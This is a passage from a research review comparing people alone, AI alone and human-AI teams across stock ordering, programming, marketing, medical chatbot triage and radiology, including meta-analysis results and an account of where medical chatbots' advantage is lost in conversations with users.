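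Participants who could only send guidance did no better than the model without guidance. Baek and colleagues think a stronger model, or a better way to turn people's advice into orders, might change this.

The AI-alone condition could also have been a little stronger. In a larger test without people, when deliveries were reliable, results were better if the language model forecast demand and the algorithm did the final calculation. But the difference on real products was small (0.537 against 0.525), so this change would probably not have closed the gap with the assisted participants.

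### Programming

The coding benchmark from the start of the report, *CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2025), has a much larger gap between the team and the AI, mainly because its designers looked for tasks that AI couldn't do. They wrote 45 types of programming task with vague requirements, diagrams or poorly documented old code, and added repetitive work to slow down anyone coding by hand. They kept a type only if a widely used model solved at most 5% of the versions they tried and each of several leading models solved at most 10%.

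The participants were 45 computer science students and recent graduates who regularly used coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps. Each had an hour per task and did two tasks alone and two with Copilot running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They passed 17 of 90 tasks alone (18.89%) and 28 of 90 with the AI (31.11%). Claude Sonnet 4 by itself passed 3 of 450 (0.67%). Its pass rate was 2.89% when a researcher fixed procedural failures without helping with the reasoning.

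Of the 11 extra tasks that people passed with the AI, 2 were easy, 4 were medium and 5 were hard. About half the participants said they had adopted a fundamentally different approach that the AI proposed, so the AI contributed ideas as well as typing.

Because the choice of tasks kept the AI-alone score close to zero, any human-AI team that beat people working alone would also beat the AI. The benchmark is still good evidence that AI can help people with work it can't do alone.

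Its models also date from July 2025, which is old for this field, and Luo and colleagues warn that later ones may solve some of the tasks unaided. Agents already need little help with some long tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people tried to reproduce the results of published papers by rerunning their code. People working by hand took 2.11 times as long as people with an agent. The agent did everything except two set-up steps in 19 of the 25 sessions that used one, so most of the time saved came from the agent. It also repaired missing or broken files for four papers where people couldn't.

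### Marketing emails

Chicago Booth Review's *AI Is Coming for the Marketing Department* describes three two-week trials that Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu ran with Wine Access, an online wine retailer. Each trial drew on the 27,500 subscribers to a newsletter that promotes one wine at a time. Some customers got emails written by the company's three writers, some got emails written by an AI, and some got AI drafts that a person had edited. A control group got no newsletter.

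All three kinds of email raised profits far above the control group's, and the differences between them were mostly too small to detect. In two trials the researchers used a model trained on the company's best emails. In the third they used Claude with a simple prompt, and its emails did significantly better than the staff's. The projected annual profit was about $5.5 million with Claude's emails and $5 million with the staff's, although part of that difference came from lower writing costs.

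Having a human edit the AI's drafts cost more than using them unedited, without a detectable increase in sales. The writers cost $375,000 a year. Full automation would cut that by 90% with the trained model or 83% with Claude, while keeping a human editor would cut it by 83% or 75%, respectively. The editor would cost an extra $26,000 to $30,000 a year.

Dubé and Xu (2025) calculated in the public registration of one of the trials, *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study II*, that the writers' emails would have to earn about 53 cents more per customer every two weeks for the company to prefer the writers. That is roughly the writers' pay divided among the subscribers.

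People still did some work in the AI-alone condition. The registration lists a fact-checker independent of the writers for every group, and according to Chicago Booth Review's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?*, a writer reviewed the AI's emails. The trials therefore compare human editing with human checking, and can't show what would happen if nobody read the emails before they went out. Two weeks is also too short to learn whether customers would tire of the emails.

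### Advertising images

NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* describes a study that compared ads by human experts, the experts' ads after an AI had modified them, and ads an AI made from scratch. The ads made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than the experts' ads. The modified ads did not do significantly better than the originals.

In this study the AI edited people's work, whereas at Wine Access people edited the AI's. NYU Stern attributes the poor result to forcing the AI to work within an existing design. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that viewers often found the modified ads less credible. An employer may therefore get less from an AI by asking it to polish a designer's work than by letting it create a design from scratch.

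The AI's advantage depended on viewers not knowing that AI was used. In a field test, ads that disclosed the use of AI got about 31.5% fewer clicks than unlabelled human ads. AI alone might therefore lose its advantage wherever advertisers have to label AI images.

The choice of AI matters too. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Images from an AI system that searched for those likely to attract clicks had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.78% for images from a model tuned only for attractiveness and 0.65% for a professional designer's images. In a second test 18 months later, without retraining, the system's lead over the company's new human-designed campaign was much smaller (3.38% against 3.24%). Marketers vetted the AI's images for brand standards, but the comparison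 had no separate group of designers working with AI.

Other evidence is less favourable to AI. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) reports that human-made ads scored 11 points above a benchmark for predicted short-term sales, while AI-made ads scored 5 points below it. *AI Disguise* analyses more than 16 billion ad impressions and finds that AI-made images got more clicks than human-made ones only if they didn't look AI-made. Clicks are easier to get than sales, so studies that count clicks may overstate what an AI-made ad is worth to the advertiser.

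### Abstracts and ideas

In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), people edited scientific abstracts, some of which were written by AI. They made an average of 300 edits per session, but the final quality did not improve. Their edits helped weak passages and tended to harm the best ones. Part of that pattern could be a statistical artefact, because if the quality scores are noisy, the highest-scoring passages will tend to score lower the next time regardless of the edits.

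In idea generation, an AI might be paired with a second AI instead of a person. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026) found that pairs of AI agents produced more creative solutions than pairs of people on all three tasks, and that a single AI beat the human pairs on two. The AI pairs also beat the single AI on two tasks. But no person worked with an AI in this experiment, so we can't tell whether a person or a second AI would have been the better partner.

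### Why the results differ

| Study | Task and measure | AI | People alone | Mixed condition | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Ordering stock, share of ideal profit | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.466 | 0.534 | 0.482 |
| Luo and colleagues | Programming, tasks passed | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.89% | 31.11% | 0.67% |
| Chicago Booth Review | Wine emails, gross profit | Trained model or Claude | About the same | About the same | About the same, but better than staff with Claude |
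| NYU Stern | Ad images, clicks compared with experts' ads | Image generator | Baseline | No significant gain | Up to 19% more |

The results differ partly because AI can finish some jobs alone but not others. Luo and colleagues chose tasks that the AI couldn't finish, so people were indispensable. An AI can produce a complete email or image by itself, and in those studies combining AI and human work made no detectable difference to customers' behaviour.

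People may also have more chances to help in long tasks. In the stock game, participants saw the result of each order before placing the next, so they could notice a missing delivery and make up for it. The programmers could run some of the tests as they worked. A marketing writer sees no sales until the email has gone out, and the doctors in the diagnostic trials usually judged a written case without learning whether they were right. This explanation is only a guess, because the studies also differed in their models, participants and measures. Researchers could test it by having people play the stock game with and without seeing results between orders.

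The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI teams showed losses in decision tasks and gains in creation tasks, on average. But in the studies in the table, people added something to stock ordering, where profit shows which decisions were good, and nothing measurable to emails or images. Four studies are too few to overturn an average, but they are a reason not to assume that people will improve AI's creative work.

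### Where the AI-alone score is missing

Three-arm field experiments are still rare outside marketing, and some of the largest field experiments on AI at work have no AI-alone arm. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, for example, researchers randomly assigned 791 professionals at Procter & Gamble to work on product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it.

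Fang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Generative AI and Firm Productivity*, added generative AI to seven customer-facing processes at an online retailer. Sales gains ranged from 0% to 16.3%, depending on the process. These figures don't separate the AI's contribution from that of the retailer's staff. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) compared ads from human-AI teams with ads from pairs of people in a test on the social network X with about 4.9 million impressions. The two sets of ads performed about equally well.

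In law, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with an assistant that checks debt cases in which the defendant never responded. The 66 law students who took part were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster with the assistant than without it. They had more time than court staff, who spend an average of four minutes on a case. Hurried reviewers in court may simply accept what the assistant recommends, so its own accuracy matters a great deal.

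Forecasting experiments sometimes use a different outside standard, such as a market's implied probabilities. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts from 12 teams without AI and 14 teams with a language model against a market's. A team with a model could beat the market without beating the model working alone.

Three-way field trials of job interviews and customer service are even harder to find. One obstacle is that an AI-alone condition in a working firm sends the AI's output straight to real people, and companies understandably want somebody to check it first. The bail trial avoided this problem by scoring the algorithm's recommendations without letting it decide anything. But researchers can't fully score a job interview or a reply to a customer until an applicant or customer has experienced it.

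## What does the pooled evidence show?

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. The studies measure different things, such as accuracy on X-rays or the quality of a summary, so researchers first convert every result to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation of the participants' scores, with a correction for small samples. If people alone average 70 with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 78, then *g* is about 0.8. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. The same 8-point difference would give a *g* of only about 0.4 if the standard deviation were 20, because *g* depends on how much participants' scores vary.

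The researchers then average the values of *g*, giving more weight to the more precise ones. An experiment that tests several versions of an AI supplies several values, so a good analysis doesn't treat those values as independent.

### Two averages

For their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers and kept 74 that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. Their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, covers only generative AI. For this review, they did not require an AI-alone score but used one when available.

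| | 2024 review | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Effects with an AI-alone score | 370 | 171 |
| Team against people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of people and AI | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

On average, both analyses found weak but not strong complementarity. They share few studies, so the second is close to a replication of the first, although the same researchers ran both.

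In the 2026 column, the 0.53 gain from using generative AI comes from 451 experiments, but the 0.35 shortfall against the AI alone comes from only 54, so the two figures shouldn't be read as a single finding. The AI also isn't always the better baseline. In the 2024 review, the teams scored 0.30 above the AI alone, although the interval (−0.03 to 0.62) just includes zero.

Across several experiments, human-AI teams can score higher on average than people alone and AI alone, yet lower than the better of the two in each experiment. Suppose people score 90 and the AI 60 in one experiment, people score 60 and the AI 90 in a second, and the team scores 85 in both. People and the AI each average 75, so the team's average is 10 points higher, but in each experiment the team is 5 points behind the better of the two.

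### Who was stronger alone

The 2024 averages combine two opposite results. In the peer-review reports published by Nature Human Behaviour, a referee complained that a single pooled figure "masks important information" and asked for separate results according to whether the humans or the AI were stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues added them.

| Effects in the 2024 review | Number | Team against people alone | Team against AI alone | Team against the better of the two |
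|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger | 249 | +0.74 | −0.53 | −0.54 |
| People stronger | 121 | +0.40 | +2.20 | +0.46 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | +0.65 | +0.22 | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | +0.52 | +1.07 | +0.19 |

(Where people were stronger, the first and last figures should match, because people are then the better baseline. They differ slightly because separate statistical models produced them.)

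The overall average therefore depends on which tasks researchers studied. The AI was stronger in two thirds of the effects. If people had been stronger in two thirds instead, the same subgroup results would average about +0.13, and the main finding would have been that teams beat both humans alone and AI alone. Another referee suspected that researchers favour tasks that AI does well, and Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not represent how people use AI in practice.

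A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the teams, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This may explain why it matters so much whether the person or the AI is better alone. Their example is a pair of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was equally accurate on both tasks. The team was 4 points less accurate than the AI on fake hotel reviews, where people alone did worse than the AI, and 17 points more accurate than the AI on bird photographs, where people alone did better.

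This explanation fits the data, but nobody tested it directly. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that people who are better than the AI lose nothing by ignoring its advice, while people who are worse score lower each time they wrongly overrule it. Comparing the team with whichever scored higher, the human or the AI, also biases the result slightly against the team.

### Six clinical settings

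The clinical data that Khosravi and Huo reanalysed are a useful check because the clinicians and the model judged the same cases and the model was stronger throughout. Each clinician gave a probability that the patient had the condition, which Khosravi and Huo scored as 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the condition was present and 0 if not. For example, a clinician who gives a probability of 80% when the condition is present scores 0.96. The table puts these scores on a scale of 0 to 100, and its last column gives the clinicians' gain as a share of the model's lead over them.

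| Setting | Judgments | Gain over unassisted clinicians | Gap to the model | Share of the model's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, first design, no patient history | 1,980 | +0.56 | −1.75 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray, first design, with history | 1,977 | +0.24 | −1.43 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray, second design, no history | 875 | +1.85 | −2.46 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray, second design, with history | 875 | +1.06 | −1.57 | 40% |
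| Melanoma, AI support | 1,508 | +8.36 | −2.06 | 80% |
| Melanoma, AI support with explanations | 1,508 | +7.13 | −3.28 | 68% |

The X-ray gains are tiny. A clinician would gain 0.56 by moving from 80% to about 81.5% sure of a correct diagnosis. Only the two gains with patient history could be zero. Five of the six gaps to the model are clearly real, and the gap for melanoma without explanations is borderline. But the six settings come from only two studies, so they are much weaker evidence than six separate trials that agreed.

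### Kinds of task and ways of working

The pooled evidence shows losses on decision tasks, where people choose between options or give a number, and gains on creation tasks, where they write or make something. The difference between the two is statistically significant, but the gain on creation tasks alone is not (the interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48). Vaccaro and colleagues think creative work combines insight, which people supply, with routine filling-in, which AI does well.

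The table suggests another reason. On creation tasks, teams beat AI alone by 1.07 and people alone by only 0.52, so the AI was probably the weaker party. Teams do well when that is true, whatever the task. The studies date from before July 2023, when AI wrote much worse than it does now. In the 2026 analysis, people alone and AI alone scored about the same on creation tasks. In one experiment in the 2024 review, teams did worse than people alone. People who edited an AI's summaries of posts scored 5.5 out of 7, compared with 4.7 for the AI and 5.8 for people who wrote their own.

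In that experiment the researchers divided the work in advance, with the AI drafting and the person refining. Only three experiments in the 2024 review did this. Their four effects averaged +0.22 against the better baseline, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true average could be a substantial loss or a substantial gain. In the 2026 analysis, which has more data, teams that divided the work did better than other teams, whether measured against people alone (*p* = 0.005) or against the better baseline (*p* = 0.031).

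The second result is weak evidence because Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments and did not correct for the number of tests. Also, researchers who divide the work presumably pick tasks that divide easily. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these results as ideas for new experiments, which seems right.

The two analyses had different results for AI explanations. In the 2024 analysis, teams did about equally well whether or not the AI explained its answers, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that researchers pay less attention to explanations. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone (*p* = 0.002).

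### Feedback and learning

Explanations might help only people who can find out whether the AI was right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, checked whether participants in the 74 studies from the 2024 review had a chance to learn. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and never learned the right answers. Participants received outcome feedback, meaning they were told the right answers as they worked, in only 10 studies.

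Compared with the better of the human alone and the AI alone, teams with feedback averaged +0.12 and teams without it −0.17. This difference is uncertain, but it was much larger among teams whose AI explained its answers, which averaged +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues infer that feedback teaches people when an explanation is a good reason to trust the AI, and that the poor average in the 2024 review partly reflects experiments that gave people no chance to learn this.

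None of the studies randomized feedback, however, so the ones that provided it may have differed in other ways. Of the 98 effects with feedback, 36 come from the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who chose an AI about as accurate as their participants. That similarity should help a team even without feedback. Berger and colleagues checked their result by adding the 2024 review's other features to the analysis one at a time, and its direction never changed. This check can't rule out a combined effect of several features. The +0.30 estimate is also based on only 24 effects.

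The data might also understate the benefit of feedback. Most studies report only an average over all cases, including the early ones, before participants had learned anything. In the three studies that published case-by-case data, participants followed a better AI more closely over time, but only if they had informative signals about when it was right.

### How AI agents ran the 2026 analysis

AI agents did nearly all the work on the 2026 analysis, following a plan the researchers had registered in advance. The researchers started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews. Agents then followed citations in both directions from every qualifying paper, bringing the total to 15,495 records. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403 papers. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger OpenAI model, read the papers themselves, kept 420 and extracted the scores. The system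 repeats this cycle, so its averages will change as new studies appear.

The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check, but they give no error rates from it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecked another 30 at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers. Where it disagreed about full papers, it had been unable to open the text. It found no wrong average, standard deviation or sample size in the 30 papers whose scores it checked.

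The checks found no errors in 30 papers, but as many as 10% of papers could still contain errors. The checks also provide little information about studies that the agents never found. For most publishers, the agents looked for open-access copies, so research behind a paywall may be missing.

### How far the averages can be trusted

The results vary widely. *I*², the share of variation between results that sampling error can't explain, is above 90% for every average in the first table. The spread of the true effects is more informative. In the 2024 review, the comparison with the better baseline has an estimated standard deviation of about 1.1 around the average of −0.23. If the effects follow a bell curve, 95% of them lie between about −2.4 and +1.9, and two in five are above zero. Similarly, on decision tasks scored by accuracy, the team beat the better baseline in 140 of 315 comparisons.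 The average is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular team will succeed.

The direction of the average effect is more certain than its size. In the 2024 review, the average stays between −0.28 and −0.19 when any one paper is left out. In the 2026 analysis, removing the 8 most unusual of the 54 experiments shrinks the average loss from −0.35 to −0.20.

The gains over people alone are probably overestimated. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, as happens when researchers don't publish small studies with disappointing results. Vaccaro and colleagues didn't adjust for this, because they think the usual corrections can correct too much. The losses against the better of humans or AI alone show no clear sign of this bias. Selective publication is also unlikely to explain them, since journals would presumably prefer studies in which the team won.

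Both analyses mix measures of speed with measures of quality, reversing the sign of completion times so that faster counts as better. This is reasonable for comparing people with and without AI. But someone who reads and checks a chatbot's answer will almost always take longer than the chatbot, so speed comparisons with the AI count against the team even when the checking catches serious errors.

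The experiments often differed from real work in their participants and settings. Berger and colleagues found that all 370 effects in the 2024 review came from laboratory or online experiments, not the field. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied 164 of those effects. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, so the averages may understate what professionals would gain.

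The AI systems tested are also old. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most experiments in the 2024 review predate the leading language models and often used simple classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories. They conclude that the review's averages may not apply to current systems. The 2026 analysis partly answers this objection by including only generative AI. But it accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take so long to publish that most of them probably tested models well behind today's.

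In the 2024 review, the average against the better baseline rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to −0.47 for 2021, +0.01 for 2022 and +0.11 for 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the overall loss disappears when only studies from 2022 and 2023 are included. After a referee asked about this variation, Vaccaro and colleagues described it as a possible sign of slow progress. The loss of 0.35 with generative AI suggests that the improvement didn't last, or that it came from a change in the tasks and systems researchers chose to study.

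## How does the AI's advantage get lost in conversation?

The pooled averages show that when an AI outperforms people, people using it usually do worse than the AI does alone, but they don't show where the right answer gets lost. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults to decide what to do about a medical problem and kept the transcripts of those who used a chatbot, which makes it possible to trace the loss.

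Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The scenarios described the patient's symptoms, life and medical history, and included irrelevant details so that participants had to work out what mattered.

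Participants were randomly assigned to a control group or to one of three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone chose a course of action and named the conditions behind their choice. Naming at least one condition from the doctors' list counted as a right answer, with no penalty for wrong guesses.

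Bean and colleagues added an AI-alone condition after registering their plan, in which they gave each model the full scenario and the same questions. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group did so in more than 40%, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. On this measure, the study didn't find even weak complementarity.

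The models had a smaller advantage in choosing a course of action. Alone, they were right in 56.3% of cases, while people using them were right in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

### Following the answer through the conversation

A chatbot's knowledge helps only if the user gives it enough information, its reply contains the right answer, and the user adopts that answer. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which gives a score between the AI-alone score and the users' final score.

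| How often a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation between model and participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% | Below 34.5% |

Averaged over the models, the score was 26 points lower in the conversations than when the models were given the whole scenario, and at least 34 points lower again in the participants' final answers. So more than half of the loss came after a relevant condition had appeared on the participant's screen.

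Command R+ did worst when tested alone, but a relevant condition came up most often in its conversations. Its users named the fewest relevant conditions of any group. Someone choosing a chatbot for the public could pick a different one depending on which of these measures they used.

### What users left out

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the user mentioned more symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

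Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress, which limited what the model was likely to suggest. One user seems to have held information back to test the model's suggestions against it later.

Users can also pass their mistakes on to the AI. In the survival-ranking task in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people made a first ranking of items and then consulted an AI. When more of a user's errors reappeared in the AI's advice, the advice tended to be worse and the user's final score lower. This is a correlation, so some of it may reflect harder rankings or weaker participants.

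### What the models replied

Two people with the brain-bleed scenario told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised emergency care. The other didn't, and GPT-4o suggested lying down in a dark room, which could be fatal.

The user left out an important fact here that a doctor would have asked about. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), Amelung, Bean and colleagues had two experts rate 12 of the study's longest conversations on a scale for assessing how medical school applicants talk to patients. The models were generally polite but rarely asked targeted questions, so users had to work out for themselves what was important.

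The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing information. In two of the 30 transcripts, a model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones as the user supplied more detail. In another, a model advised a participant in the UK to call an incomplete US phone number and then Australia's emergency number.

### What users adopted

The models mentioned 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed 1.3 conditions in their final answers, of which 39% were relevant. They therefore chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Two participants seemed to judge the advice as they would a person's, and one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

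Laypeople may be unable to tell good medical answers from poor ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences in quality between three chatbots' answers, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably and much alike. Answers can also be hard to act on because of their layout. *CARE-Bench* (2026) describes replies that are relevant but mix self-care tips, emergency warnings and follow-up questions, so a lay reader can't easily see what to do now.

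One trial removed the conversation. Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, showed 600 people a case based on a real patient's own description and asked whether it needed emergency care, a doctor or self-care. Participants then saw a prewritten reply to the whole case and could change their answer. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after a reply from Ada, a symptom checker, but barely changed after one from ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

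So a complete case isn't always enough. But the advice may have been part of the problem, since ChatGPT is worse at judging urgency than at naming diseases. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases, with no users involved. The best model gave correct advice 74% of the time, and newer models were no better overall.

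### Splitting the loss in other studies

Researchers can divide the gap in the same way wherever they have transcripts:

whole-case score − final score = (whole-case score − conversation score) + (conversation score − final score)

The first bracket still mixes the user's omissions with the model's mistakes. Researchers could separate them by putting everything each user told the model into a single prompt and scoring the reply. Suppose this gave 80 right answers out of 100, and that the other scores were 95 for the whole case, 69 for the conversation and 34 for the final answer, roughly as in the study by Bean and colleagues. Then 15 answers were lost because users left things out, 11 because the model handled the conversation badly and 35 because users didn't adopt the right answers they saw. A chatbot that asks better questions might recover most of the 15, but it would recover few of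 the 35.

The last figure is a net loss, since some users name a correct condition that the chatbot never mentioned. The figure also depends on the scoring rule. When one match is enough and wrong guesses aren't penalized, a longer list is more likely to score, so people who cut 2.2 suggestions to 1.3 would lose points even if they cut sensibly.

Studies differ in how much of the loss comes from the right answer never appearing in the conversation and how much comes from people not adopting it. In the nephrology trial, everyone saw GPT-5's fixed suggestion, so the whole loss came from people not adopting it. In *ChatBench*, when conversations went wrong on questions GPT-4o could reliably answer alone, most had never contained the right answer. In at least half of the UK participants' failures, a relevant condition had come up in the conversation.

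### Tests that missed the problem

Developers often test medical chatbots on exam questions. Bean and colleagues took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models scored higher on these than their users had in the trial in 56 of 60 comparisons, and in several cases a benchmark score above 80% went with a user score below 20%. The two kinds of score were largely unrelated. (Some conditions had only a handful of questions, which would hide a weak relationship.)

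Simulated patients were little better at predicting how real people would do. Bean and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to play a patient with no medical knowledge and had it consult each model about each scenario ten times. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real users did. Their results also varied too little, since in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. Scenarios that were easy for simulated users were only slightly easier for people choosing a course of action, and no easier for people naming conditions.

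Other work suggests that results depend on how well the users are simulated. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers of AI shopping assistants with real ones. The assistants' success rate changed by up to 9 points depending on which model simulated the customer. The simulations underestimated the assistants on hard tasks and overestimated them on moderately difficult ones, and they were least realistic for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

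*SimulatorArena* (2025) reported more encouraging results for simulators that received profiles of real users, including their background and writing style. These simulators' ratings of AI assistants had a rank correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings in maths tutoring and document writing. The simulator that Chang and colleagues trained on real *ChatBench* users also predicted accuracy better than an AI-alone score. Simulators built from data on real users therefore seem worth using to compare chatbots, but just telling a model to act like a patient is a poor substitute for a trial.

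### Does the result apply to real patients and newer models?

Participants acted out symptoms they didn't have. Real patients can notice things that no script mentions, and they care more about the answer than someone paid a flat £2.25. But the control group was acting for the same pay and still did better. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of about 11,000 real health conversations with chatbots, concludes that real users may also omit context without meaning to, which can lead to misleading replies. Acting may even have made the task easier in one way, because participants had a written description of their symptoms in front of them.

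The AI-alone score has a more serious weakness. It is a fair matched condition, but patients at home have no written case to give the chatbot, so the score of 94.9% overstates how well they would do by simply accepting its advice. The conversation scores of 66% to 73% are closer estimates, but still generous because they count a relevant condition even when it appeared among wrong ones.

The models date from 2024 and are far behind today's. But better medical knowledge could hardly have closed this gap, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole case. To close it, newer models would have to be better at asking questions and giving clear answers.

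Some recent models still gave advice too early. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026 on four scripted patients who opened with vague messages. In 9 of 12 conversations, the first reply recommended home care before the patient had answered any questions. When the researchers instructed the models to ask questions first, no first reply recommended home care.

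Even with the instruction, only one of three models asked about chronic illness or medication in its first reply to a scripted patient who complained of vomiting and suspected food poisoning. Without it, none did. The patient only later revealed insulin-treated diabetes and a skipped dose, a dangerous combination. Hua and colleagues ran each script once per condition, and no real person had to act on the advice, so the test shows how these models open a conversation but not how much of the AI's advantage users would lose.

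### Chatbots that ask the questions

People don't necessarily answer a chatbot's questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) developed a Google chatbot that asks about the user's situation, and tested several versions with people who had their own health questions. When an early version asked several questions before giving any answer, all ten participants replied to them. When a later version placed its questions in or after long answers, only one participant answered them directly, and another thought they were rhetorical.

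The final version kept its questions in the chat and showed its answer so far in a separate column. In a blinded comparison, 130 people rated it more helpful and better tailored to them than an ordinary chatbot, but had no clear preference for which to use next time. The study measured what people liked, so it can't show whether they understood their condition better.

Another approach is to prepare the user. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, randomly assigned 2,113 people in China to use a medical chatbot with or without short lessons beforehand on how to talk to it. Those who had the lessons had longer conversations and showed more awareness of their health needs (2.95 against 2.34 out of 5). The gain was about twice as large for people aged 40 or over as for younger people. But the score was based on the conversations and did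 not measure the decisions that participants made afterwards.

The best evidence that an AI can collect the facts itself comes from a Boston clinic. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) had 100 patients chat with a newer version of AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE asked questions, summarized its understanding so the patient could correct it, and then suggested possible diagnoses. The eventual diagnosis was on its list in 90% of cases and in its top three in 75%.

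That is close to what the older models achieved with a complete written case, but the comparison is loose. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and each patient had a single complaint and had to use a computer rather than a phone. The doctors also received AMIE's list before the appointment, which may have influenced the diagnosis that researchers later scored the list against. The study scored AMIE's list, whereas the largest loss among UK participants came after a relevant condition had appeared in the chat. To measure that loss for a chatbot that asks questions, researchers would need to have patients write down, before they see the doctor, what they think is wrong and what they plan to do.

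## Why do experts not make full use of better advice?

The people in the UK study had little medical knowledge to help them judge a chatbot's suggestions. But specialists also lose much of the AI's advantage, even when they can see its answer. The most detailed evidence on why comes from an experiment with radiologists.

### Radiologists and an X-ray algorithm

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists, most of them through companies that read scans remotely for US hospitals. The radiologists judged chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Sometimes they also saw predictions from CheXpert, an algorithm that gives a probability for each abnormality, and sometimes the patient's clinical history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. Each radiologist worked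 with neither, with only the predictions, with only the history, and with both.

Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers measured the accuracy of every answer by its agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. The panel had the clinical history while CheXpert had only the X-ray, which if anything put the algorithm at a disadvantage.

CheXpert alone was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its score was 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A formula that combined radiologists' unaided readings with CheXpert's predictions scored 0.88, so the radiologists' readings contained information that CheXpert's predictions lacked.

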